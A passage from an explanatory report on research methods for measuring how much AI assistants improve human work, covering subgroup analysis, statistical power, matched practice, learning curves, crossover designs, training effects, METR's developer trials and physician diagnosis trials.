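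Weaker agents' ratings rose most, and most of the fall in total chat time was among them. In the top fifth of agents, ratings fell, more customers were dissatisfied, and more came back with the same problem. Customers rated agents from 1 to 5, so the best agents' ratings probably had little room to rise. That limit could hide an improvement, but it can't explain why these agents did worse than equally rated colleagues without the tool, and it doesn't affect the number of repeat contacts.

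Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to disrupted routines. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly in its later stages. Excessive trust in the drafts is an unlikely cause, because top performers used them less than others did. Testing several outcomes in five groups makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, but three measures of quality moved in the same direction. The study confirms that AI can narrow the gap between workers, but the gap narrowed partly because the top performers got worse.

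### Sorting people by a predicted score

When an experiment has no pretest, researchers who want to know whether a treatment helps people who would otherwise do badly may predict each person's unaided score from facts such as age, education and work history. They fit the prediction to the control arm's results, apply it to everyone, divide people into low, middle and high groups by predicted score, and compare the arms within each group. Abadie, Chingos and West (2013), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, show that this procedure exaggerates the benefit to the low group and understates the benefit to the high group.

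The bias comes from using the control participants' outcomes twice, first to fit the formula that sorts people into groups and then to measure the AI's effect. Suppose a control participant with an unusual background has a bad day. The formula partly adapts to her result and predicts low scores for people like her, which pushes her into the low group. The control arm's low group therefore includes more people who happened to do badly, which lowers its average. The AI arm's outcomes weren't used to fit the formula, so a bad day doesn't affect which group its members are placed in. As a result, the AI arm scores higher than the control arm in the low group even if the AI does nothing. In the high group, control participants who happened to do well raise the control average, which makes the AI look less helpful than it is.

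Abadie and colleagues show how large the error can be, using an American job training trial of 1,681 men offered training and 849 controls. On average, the offer raised earnings over 30 months by $1,516. The flawed procedure put the gain at $2,380 for the men with the lowest predicted earnings, which suggested that training helped those in most need. They then recalculated each control participant's prediction without using his own outcome. The estimate for the low group became small and statistically insignificant, while the estimate for the high group rose to $3,647. Sorting the men by their actual earnings before the trial gave similar results. In simulations where training had no effect on anyone, the flawed procedure was wrong by more than $1,000 in both the low and high groups.

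The bias shrinks in large samples and grows with the number of background facts in the formula. Among the sample sizes the paper simulates, it is worst at 200 people, which is more than the median uplift study has. Leaving out each person's own result when fitting the formula removes most of the bias. So does repeatedly splitting the control arm at random, fitting the formula on one part and estimating the effect with the other. The writing, consulting and Alibaba experiments avoid the problem altogether because they measured people's actual performance beforehand.

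### How many people it takes

Even a protected comparison needs far more people to detect a difference in benefit between weaker and stronger performers than to detect an average benefit. With *n* people in each arm and a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the estimated average effect is 2σ²/*n*. Splitting both arms at the pretest median leaves *n*/2 people in each cell, so the estimated effect within each half has a variance of 4σ²/*n*. The variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum of their variances, 8σ²/*n*, which is four times the variance of the average effect.

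Detecting a difference in how much AI helps weaker and stronger performers takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large as the average effect. Without adjusting for a pretest, a study needs about 250 people per arm to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between the weaker half's gain and the stronger half's, compared with 63 for an average effect of that size. A difference of 0.25 takes about 1,000 per arm. Using each person's exact pretest score instead of splitting people into two halves reduces the number of people needed to detect these differences by about a third, if the benefit changes steadily with ability.

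In a study of 110 people, the 95% interval around the difference between AI's effect on the weaker half and its effect on the stronger half extends about 0.75 standard deviations on either side. Such a study could easily miss a large interaction, so finding none doesn't mean that AI helps everyone equally. A statistically significant gain in the weaker half and an insignificant one in the stronger half don't show that AI helps weaker performers more, because the two gains may hardly differ. Even with the 385 consultants in the product experiment, the margin would be about 0.4 standard deviations if the three arms were equal in size and the analysis combined the two with AI.

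Analysts can also divide a sample in many ways. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on individual programming tasks. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD disclosed choosing the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margin of error. METR's own interval for its newly recruited developers ran from 15% faster to 9% slower, so a 7-point difference between two groups of tasks could easily be noise.

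### Weak at the task or weak with the tool

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment in education, found that who gained from AI also depended on skill in using it ("AI Interaction Competence"). Brief training and guidance narrowed the spread of results without lowering the average. AI could therefore narrow the gap between good and bad writers while opening one between people who have practised using it and people who haven't.

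The second experiment with consultants suggests that training does not always help. It gave 373 consultants a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to mislead users, because the decisive clue was in interview notes that the model handled badly. Harvard Business School reports that 84.5% of the control arm answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview of prompting. Together, the two AI arms scored about 19 points below the control arm, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The further drop in the trained arm is less certain. If each arm had about 124 people, the 95% interval for the difference between the two AI arms runs from about 1 point in the trained arm's favour to 22 points against it.

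## What counts as equal practice?

A *matched-effort design* gives every arm the same amount of time, number of tasks or training before researchers measure the outcome. But when AI changes how fast people work, researchers can't equalise both time and number of tasks. If AI halves the time each task takes, people using it finish twice as many tasks in the same number of minutes. Researchers therefore have to decide what "equal practice" means, and there are at least four reasonable answers.

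Researchers can give both arms equal minutes of practice. This suits a teacher with a 50-minute lesson, or an employer who has set aside an afternoon for training. When AI makes each task faster, equal minutes favour the AI arm, because its members complete more tasks. How much they gain depends on whether a task done with AI teaches as much as one done alone.

Researchers can give both arms the same number of tasks, as teachers do when they set homework. This comparison shows whether people learn as much from an exercise done with AI as from the same exercise done alone. It tends to favour the control arm on a later test without AI, because people in that arm spend longer thinking about each exercise. It also leaves out the time AI saves, unless researchers report time as a separate outcome.

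Researchers can have everyone practise until they reach the same standard, such as eight correct answers out of ten, and measure how long each person takes. That time matters to an employer who wants to know how soon a recruit can work alone. The measure favours the AI group if AI makes practice faster. If people may use the AI during the assessment, the group's advantage is much larger but partly illusory, because someone can reach the standard by copying answers.

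Researchers can instead equalise total time, counting the hours people spend learning the tool as well as the hours they spend on the task. Someone deciding whether to adopt an assistant needs this comparison. In a short study it favours the control group, which has no new tool to learn, but a few hours of learning hardly matter over a year of work.

### The learning curve

How much the choice matters depends on how quickly people improve. Psychologists describe this with a learning curve, and the best-known version is the power law of practice:

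time on the *n*th task = *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *a* is the time the first task takes and *b* sets how steeply the time falls. If *b* is 0.2, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 13%, whether the person goes from one task to two or from 50 to 100. Early practice therefore brings much larger gains than later practice. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) state the law for performance in general and try to explain it with a computer model of how people learn.

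The main evidence came from a paper the same two researchers had published a year earlier. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks ranging from motor skills to problem solving. They averaged the data across participants, and a power curve fitted better than an exponential one in all 15.

The averaging was a problem because it can make exponential curves look like a power curve. In an exponential curve, each extra task brings a constant share of the remaining improvement, while in a power curve that share shrinks. Suppose everyone follows an exponential curve, but some people learn faster than others. Everyone contributes to the average improvement at first, but later only the slow learners are still improving, which gives the average a long tail like that of a power curve. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown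 and Mewhort refitted the curves for each person separately, using 17 data sets, and the exponential fit better in most cases.

Evans and colleagues then allowed for a delay at the start, so that learning can be slow, then fast, then slow again. This delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the task types they analysed. It may suit AI tools, since a user could make little progress until she finds a good way to phrase requests. But much of the evidence comes from quick laboratory tasks such as mental arithmetic and searching a display. The power law is still convenient for rough calculations because it needs only two numbers.

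### Two beginners

Suppose two people are new to a kind of task, and only one has an AI assistant. The first task takes 100 minutes without the AI and 80 with it, and *b* is 0.2 for both people. For total cost, also suppose that the AI user first needs a two-hour course. The table compares the two people under each meaning of equal practice.

| What is equal | Beginner with AI | Beginner without AI |
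|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of practice | Finishes 10 tasks | Finishes 7 tasks |
| 10 tasks | Takes 10.0 hours | Takes 12.4 hours |
| Practice until a task takes under an hour | 5 tasks, 5.5 hours | 13 tasks, 15.5 hours |
| 10 hours in total, including the course | Finishes 7 tasks | Finishes 7 tasks |

The AI makes every task 20% faster but cuts the time needed to reach the one-hour standard by almost two-thirds. Learning slows with practice, so the unaided beginner needs many extra tasks to make up a modest difference in speed. If the course counts toward the ten hours, the AI user finishes no more tasks than the unaided beginner. These figures describe work with the AI still available, and we can't infer either person's unaided skill from them.

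### An expert with a new tool

Many people who receive an AI assistant at work are experienced at the task but new to the tool. Suppose a worker with the same unaided learning curve has reached her 100th task, which takes her 39.8 minutes. She then switches to the AI and starts at the beginning of the AI-assisted curve.

| Task with the AI | Time with the AI | Compared with 39.8 minutes unaided |
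|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80.0 minutes | About twice as long |
| 10th | 50.5 minutes | 27% longer |
| 100th | 31.8 minutes | 20% shorter |

Researchers will find that the AI doubles her working time if they test her on the first day, but cuts it by a fifth if they test her after 100 tasks. Both results are correct because they estimate the AI's effect after different amounts of practice.

If her unaided speed would have stayed at 39.8 minutes, the AI first saves her time on the 33rd task. By then she has lost nearly five hours, which she doesn't recover until the 95th task. If she would have kept improving without the AI, it first saves her time on the 49th task, and she recovers the lost time after about 170. A firm that stopped the trial after 40 tasks could reasonably conclude that the AI had cost it money, even though the tool would eventually save money overall.

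The example assumes that none of her earlier practice helps her once she has the AI. If all of it did, she would take 31.8 minutes from the start. A real expert's first attempt would probably take between 31.8 and 80 minutes, and the exact time can only be found by measuring it.

The dispute over the form of the curve also means that a study ending after ten tasks can't reliably predict what practised users will gain. An exponential curve that levels off at 45 minutes can pass through the same two points as the power curve, 80 minutes on the first task and 50.5 on the tenth. The two curves never differ by more than about 4 minutes over those tasks, so ordinary variation between tasks could easily hide the difference. By the 100th task, the power curve has fallen to 31.8 minutes, while the exponential is still at 45. If the exponential is right, she would never work faster with the AI than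 without it.

### Giving everyone both conditions

Researchers can avoid differences in starting ability between arms by having the same people work both with and without AI. In this *crossover design*, researchers either randomise the order of the two conditions or counterbalance it, meaning that equal numbers of people follow each order. The design yields more data per person, which helps when participants are scarce or expensive. METR used a similar design in its experiment on programmers, but randomised individual tasks instead of people.

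The drawback is that the first condition can affect how people perform in the second. People may do better on the second attempt because they have practised, or worse because they are tired (an *order effect*). Something specific to the first condition may also carry into the second (a *carryover effect*), as when someone learns a method from an AI assistant and keeps using it when working without the assistant.

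Counterbalancing removes such effects only if they are the same in both directions. Suppose people average *m* on a first attempt without AI, and AI adds *e*. An earlier attempt without AI adds *p* to a later attempt with AI, and an earlier attempt with AI adds *q* to a later attempt without AI.

| Order | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then AI | *m* | *m* + *e* + *p* |
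| AI, then unaided | *m* + *e* | *m* + *q* |

With equal numbers in each order, the average with AI is *m* + *e* + *p*/2 and the average without it is *m* + *q*/2. The estimated effect is therefore

*e* + (*p* − *q*)/2.

If *p* and *q* are both 10 points, they cancel and the estimate is exactly *e*. If people learn 10 points' worth by working alone but nothing when the AI writes their answers, *p* is 10, *q* is zero, and the study overstates the AI's effect by 5 points. If people learn more with the AI than alone, *q* is larger than *p* and the study understates the effect. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce either error.

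Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, stress that researchers cannot verify this symmetry before the experiment. They advise against using the design to estimate an average effect unless practical constraints require it. The first half of the experiment is still an ordinary randomised trial, because nobody has yet worked under the other condition. Researchers can report that half separately, but they lose the extra precision of the full design.

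One remedy is a washout period, a gap between the two conditions that lets the effects of the first fade. It works better for drugs than for skills, because someone who learns to debug a program on Monday will probably still know how on Friday. Using different tasks in the two conditions reduces the carryover of specific answers but not of general methods.

Psychologists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether to test the same people in several conditions or use a separate group for each. Poulton thought that experimenters should ordinarily avoid testing the same people in several conditions, or should check the results against separate groups. Greenwald (1976) replied that separate groups are not a perfect standard either, because people bring context from outside the laboratory. In an AI study, that context includes any years they have spent using chatbots.

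### The same task three times

An experiment with 12 students illustrates how uneven carryover can be. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that watches what a person is doing through an augmented-reality headset and talks them through each step. The tasks were making tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applying a tourniquet. Participants did the same task three times, once with only a brief description of the goal, once with written instructions and once with the AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the six possible orders.

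On first attempts, people succeeded 20% of the time unaided, 29% with written instructions and 70% with the AI. On later attempts, the results depended on how they had started:

| Guidance on this attempt | First attempt | After starting unaided | After starting on paper | After starting with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20% | – | 50% | 67% |
| Paper | 29% | 60% | – | 75% |
| AI | 70% | 100% | 80% | – |

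Starting with the AI raised later unaided success by 47 points, while starting unaided raised later success with the AI by 30. If we leave out the written instructions, the formula gives 50 + (30 − 47)/2, or about 42 points. This is about 8 points less than the 50-point advantage on first attempts because the two practice gains are unequal. Part of the difference between the gains may be a ceiling effect, since later success with the AI reached 100%.

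Bellos and colleagues conclude that the AI is an effective training tool as well as an assistant. They acknowledge that repetition alone might improve performance, but argue that people gained more after using the AI than after the other methods. The empty cells in the table make it hard to tell how much more. Nobody made tea twice unaided, so the experiment cannot separate what people learned from the AI from what they would have learned from any first attempt. The difference between 67% after AI and 50% after written instructions is much smaller than the rise from 20% to 67%.

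The practice was also equal only in number of tasks. A first attempt took 187 seconds on average with the AI and 106 unaided, so people who began with the AI practised for about 76% longer. AI usually saves time, but here it slowed people down. Matching practice by minutes instead would have given those who began with the AI fewer attempts.

The samples are also very small. The unrounded success rate for written instructions, 28.57%, corresponds to two successes in seven attempts or a multiple of that, and each person made several attempts. The large advantage on first attempts is better supported than any ranking of how much people learned from each method.

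### Is saved time part of the effect?

A serious objection to matching at all is that extra practice can be a benefit of having the AI. People adopt AI largely because it saves time, and a student who finishes her exercises in half the time may use the rest to do more of them. If a researcher stops her once she has done as many exercises as the control arm, the study removes one of the tool's main benefits and measures a situation that would never occur outside the experiment. In the example of the two beginners, matching would take away the three extra tasks that ten hours with the AI made possible.

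Whether a result should include the effect of saved time depends on the estimand, as it does for any extra hours that people choose to work. If a school wants to know what will happen when every pupil gets an assistant, the result should include the extra practice that the saved time allows. The result should leave that practice out if the school wants to know whether the assistant explains fractions better than a textbook, because longer lessons with the textbook could provide it too.

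The objection applies least to matching minutes, since people with AI can still use the time they save to do extra tasks. It applies more to matching the number of tasks, which removes the extra practice along with the time. Letting time vary does not guarantee a realistic answer either, because the value of the saved time depends on what the study lets people do with it. A paid volunteer who finishes early may go home, while an employee may get another assignment.

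### An older argument about computers in class

Education researchers had a similar argument about earlier computers. *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, 1980) combined 59 evaluations and found that computer-based teaching raised students' achievement by a small but statistically significant amount. Other reviews found that students could also cover the same objectives in less time with computers.

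Richard Clark claimed in 1983 that there were "no learning benefits to be gained from employing any specific medium". In *Confounding in Educational Computing Research* (1985), he argued that most studies comparing computer lessons with ordinary ones were confounded, because the lessons could also differ in teaching method, content and novelty. If a computer course has better exercises, a teacher might get the same results by printing them. By the same reasoning, if a course leads students to spend longer on the material, the extra time could explain its results.

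Kozma (1991) replied that researchers should study what a medium can do together with the methods that use it, because both interact with how people build knowledge. A computer that responds immediately to each student's mistake allows a kind of teaching that a printed worksheet can't provide. Holding the method constant would then remove much of the reason for using the computer. Clark's position makes more sense for someone asking why students learned more, and Kozma's for someone choosing between whole courses, as long as the more expensive course's advantage isn't simply due to better exercises.

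### An AI tutor against a physics class

The same questions apply to a Harvard trial of a ChatGPT-based tutor by Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes the trial, a crossover experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates in autumn 2023. One week, a randomly chosen group learned a topic in class while the others used the tutor in their dormitories, supervised over Zoom. The groups swapped the following week. The topics were surface tension and fluid flow, and students took brief tests before and after each lesson.

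*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports a mean score after a lesson of 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 in class. KQED reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. With those averages, that is true only if the starting score was above about 2.8. If it was 2.5, students would have learned 1.7 times as much. The 0.8-point difference between the final scores is steadier because calculating it doesn't require a starting score.

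Carryover is a smaller concern than in the kitchen experiment, because each week covered a different topic. Students with the tutor also learned more in both weeks, and carryover can't explain the first week's result because that week is an ordinary randomised comparison.

Both arms did the same activities, so the number of tasks was roughly equal, but the AI users took less time. Giving them the remaining minutes would probably have increased their lead, or at least not reversed it. Matching by total resources is less clear-cut. Kestin had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and his own feedback notes, and had instructed it to be brief and to reveal one step at a time. That preparation takes little work per student if thousands use the tutor and a good deal if only one class does.

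The Center for Engaged Learning, which recommends the trial, describes it as an attempt to isolate the medium of teaching. It partly succeeds, because the shared activities and feedback notes deal with Clark's complaint about content. But students with the tutor worked individually, while those in class discussed problems with one another and followed the lecturer's timetable. The tutor's novelty could also have helped, because each student had only one lesson with it. The trial is therefore good evidence that this tutor taught these lessons better than this class did, but weaker evidence that the language model was the reason.

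## How much training with the AI should participants get first?

The Harvard tutor gave help one step at a time, so students probably needed little practice to use it well. How much a general-purpose assistant helps depends more on the user's skill with it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, where people studied a technical subject, that skill predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

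Researchers can train beginners before measuring uplift, but then they have to stop the training from becoming another difference between the arms.

### What a course adds besides skill with the tool

If only the AI arm takes a course, its members may learn about the task as well as the tool, as they did from the 20 extra debugging problems in the invented company. This is hard to avoid because a good lesson on prompting uses realistic examples, and watching someone ask an AI to find a fault in a program also teaches people how to find faults. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, the guidance that narrowed the spread of results took the form of conceptual maps. A map of a subject could also help someone studying it from a textbook, without AI.

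A course also gives participants an instructor's attention and can raise their expectations. People who have just watched an assistant succeed may persist longer with a hard problem, while those who learn that they must work without it may feel unfairly treated and try less. A drug trial can hide who got the drug by giving everyone identical pills, but people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested keeping the graders and analysts unaware of who had the AI. That helps protect the scoring from bias, but it doesn't change what participants believe.

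Whether participants' expectations count as a confound depends on what the study is meant to estimate. An employer who buys an assistant also gets its users' enthusiasm, and may want a result that includes its effect. Someone comparing two models, or judging what the software itself contributes, would want to exclude that effect.

### Separating the training from the AI

The simplest remedy is to give the control arm a course of equal length, but researchers still have to choose its content. A course on an unrelated subject equalises time and attention but not what people learn about the task. A course in web search gives the control arm practice with its own tools, though it may also make them better searchers than the public they represent. Researchers can also give everyone the AI course and then randomly assign access to the AI. Both arms then know the same things about the task, but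 this disappoints the half who never get to use what they learned.

Some researchers offer the control group the AI training afterwards. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the control group could choose to see the tutorial on the AI assistant after finishing the task and answering the follow-up questions. About 62% wanted to, with almost no difference between more and less educated participants. The offer is fair to the control group, but it comes too late to equalise the groups' training before the task. The comparison is therefore valid only if the tutorial teaches nothing that would have helped people working without the assistant.

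A *two-by-two design* measures the effect of the course instead of trying to cancel it. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups, with and without AI and with and without training. Suppose the groups average these invented scores:

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 54 |
| With AI | 56 | 66 |

A study with only two arms, trained AI users and untrained controls, would report an uplift of 16 points. The four groups show where the points come from:

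(66 − 50) = (56 − 50) + (54 − 50) + (66 − 56 − 54 + 50)

The AI adds 6 points for people without training. The course adds 4 points for people without the AI, because it teaches something about the task. People who have both gain 16 points, and the remaining 6 come from the course making the AI more useful. Among trained people the AI therefore adds 12 points, so a company deciding whether to give the tool to trained staff should use that figure instead of 16.

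A study with all four groups needs a lot of people. With 110 participants, the median in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the 95% interval around the AI's effect among trained people extends about 0.53 standard deviations either side. The interval around the extra benefit from combining the AI with training extends 0.75. The consulting study, whose trained arm did worse on the misleading business problem, had all of these groups except the trained controls.

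Researchers who don't want to train anyone can screen for proficiency instead. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) did this for two studies of people solving board-game puzzles. Before the first puzzle, each volunteer wrote an instruction for an AI assistant in a fictional scenario. A panel of language models graded the instructions, and only people with a median score of at least 3 out of 4 could continue. The panel's average scores correlated at 0.83 with human graders' scores. Li and colleagues used a practical test rather than a question about AI use because the question might influence people's behaviour, and because earlier work had found that frequent AI use does not directly predict skill with it.

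A screen like this also changes who the result applies to. People who write good prompts may be better than average at explaining problems in general, so screening for tool skill can raise the starting ability of the whole sample.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested stratifying the random assignment by experience with AI, or adjusting for it in the analysis. Neither method determines what share of the sample should be practised users. If an assistant raises newcomers' scores by 2 points and practised users' scores by 12, the average effect is 4 points in a sample with 80% newcomers and 7 in an evenly split one. Reporting the two effects separately lets readers work out the average for their own mix of people.

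### Sixteen programmers and a new editor

METR's first trial with programmers shows how hard it is to settle whether participants have had enough practice. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs. The tasks took about two hours on average, and for nearly all 246 of them, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

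When they could use AI, most participants used Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Later models have long since surpassed both.

Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in ability between people couldn't have produced the result. But each developer could have had far more practice at one way of working than the other. All of them had years of experience in their own code, most of it without AI. While 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT, only 44% had ever used Cursor. The researchers held a 30-minute call with each developer that included training. The training ended once the developer could ask Cursor to edit a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. The researchers also sent occasional tips after watching recordings of developers' screens.

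Before each coin flip, developers forecast how long the task would take them with AI and without it. Becker and colleagues used the second forecast much as other studies use a pretest, to adjust for how hard each task was:

log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast without AI) + error

The percentage change in time is then e^*b* − 1. The estimated *b* was about 0.17, which means that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Without the adjustment, comparing average times gives a slowdown of 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

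The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Researchers therefore can't rely on participants to say when they have had enough training, because people can feel fluent with a tool that is slowing them down.

### Were the developers too new to the tool?

The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the developers had varying levels of experience with language-model tools. One possible explanation for the slowdown is that many were still learning, since 56% had never used Cursor before the trial. On this view, the trial compared experts' best way of working with their first attempts at another.

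Becker and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made no clear difference, and the slowdown didn't shrink over developers' first 50 hours with Cursor. The researchers also judged that the developers used the editor about as well as the researchers themselves did. An unfamiliar editor is an unlikely cause too, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when using AI.

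These checks cover a short stretch of learning. The developers averaged 8.5 tasks each with AI allowed, so removing the first eight leaves little to analyse. The AI-allowed tasks took roughly 20 hours per person, so a typical newcomer to Cursor finished the trial with well under 50 hours of use. In the earlier learning-curve example, which uses invented numbers, the expert first saved time on her 33rd task with the AI. A trial with eight or nine tasks per person would miss a turning point that late.

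At publication, only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor. He worked about 25% faster with AI, which fits the inexperience explanation. A second developer later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. He was slower with AI, and adding his tasks moves the group's estimate from a 25% speedup to about zero. Two developers are too few to confirm or rule out the inexperience explanation, and their hours of practice weren't randomly assigned.

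Even if speedup clearly rose with AI experience, the cause would be ambiguous. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who use AI heavily may get worse at working without it. Their speedup would then grow because they had become slower without AI, and a graph of speedup against hours of use would look the same as if they had improved with it.

Another possible explanation for the slowdown is the developers' practice at the tasks themselves. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew well, and less on tasks where they would have needed to look things up. One developer who was using a feature called Git hooks for the first time estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another thought that AI could not do better than he could in a specialised part of the code that he maintained. If task practice is the main cause, longer training with Cursor would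 have helped these developers only modestly, because they already worked quickly and had knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked.

A few more hours of training are unlikely to have reversed the result, but there is much less evidence about the effect of hundreds of hours. Becker and colleagues accept that much more experience could plausibly produce a speedup, and they limit their conclusion to developers with moderate AI experience working on projects they know well.

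### The second trial

METR started another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out programming jobs with little supervision. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
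|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR's main concern is that the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to join. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

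Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 60% on three of them and makes no difference on the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 18% of her time. But if she leaves those three out of the trial because she isn't willing to do them without AI, the trial will show no saving, even though it still randomly assigns the remaining tasks fairly.

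For this reason METR regards its figures as a likely lower bound on the speedup for these developers. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to abandon the hardest ones, the remaining unaided times would be too short, which would again understate AI's benefit.

Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with and without AI. Calling the result a lower bound therefore assumes that refusals and withheld tasks outweigh everything else, which seems reasonable but can't be proven from the data.

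TFD tried to estimate how much could be missing. The reanalysis found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones observed, which raised the overall speedup to 20%. These assumptions were chosen to favour a large speedup, and TFD doesn't present the result as a correction. Still, the result suggests that a modest measured effect is compatible with a much larger one outside the trial.

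### Did the returning developers learn?

Returning developers were 18% faster with AI, after being part of a group that was 19% slower with it. Several months of practice might explain the change, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 50%. The interval is approximate because some of the same people contributed to both estimates.

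But the difference can't be attributed to practice, because too much else changed at once. The tools improved between the trials, and developers moved towards agents. Only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, while the early slowdown of 19% was measured across all 16. Those ten may have been the ones who found AI more useful from the start, or who least minded working without it. They also chose new tasks and were paid at a lower rate, and some people in the second trial held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

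Comparing returning developers with the new recruits doesn't isolate the effect of practice either. Returning developers appeared to gain more from AI, but the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The new recruits also worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, and METR doesn't describe them as beginners with AI. To measure learning, researchers would have to randomly assign some developers to practise for a long period and others not to, then test both groups on the same version of the same model.

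METR is considering several replacements for its design, and each creates a difficulty of its own:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, could persuade developers to accept working without AI. They would also leave less time to learn a new tool.
- Fixed tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit. Developers would then lose the deep familiarity with their own code that made the first trial distinctive.
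- Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would ease the problem of withheld tasks. METR expects more developers to refuse and less precise results, and differences in starting ability between the arms would return.

METR also plans to use records of how developers use AI, better questionnaires, and tests of agents working alone. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. None of these methods requires anyone to give up AI, but without random assignment, researchers have to guess how long the same work would have taken unaided.

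### Doctors who trained before the draw

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at LUMS, a university in Pakistan, had 60 licensed doctors complete training on language models before randomly assigning them to two groups. Half got GPT-4o as well as conventional resources, and the other half got conventional resources alone. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, specified at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

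Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. The 58 who finished averaged 71.4% with the AI and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so extra time doesn't explain the gap. Both groups had also taken the course, so any general lessons in diagnosis in it can't explain the gap either.

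The design estimates how much the AI helps doctors who have had such a course. It can't show how much the course contributed, because the trial had no untrained doctors. The participants may also have been unusually motivated, since all of them had completed the training.

An earlier trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found almost no benefit. Its 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases, and the median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that benefits may be stronger when doctors also receive training in AI. The contrast between this earlier trial and the one in Pakistan fits that idea, but the doctors in Pakistan also had a newer model and more time. Their control group scored 43%, compared with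 74% in the earlier trial, which left far more room to improve.

One way to allow for the difference in room for improvement is to compare users' gains with the AI's own advantage over the control group. In the earlier trial, the model working alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, and doctors who had it gained 2 points, about an eighth of that advantage. In Pakistan, the model alone scored roughly 39 points above the control group, and its users gained 27.5, or about 70%. This comparison supports training more strongly than the raw gains do. It isn't conclusive, because doctors who are less sure of their own answers may adopt more of the model's answers whether or not they take a course.

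Adopting more of the model's answers is dangerous when they are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. That half scored 14 percentage points lower on average than the others (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

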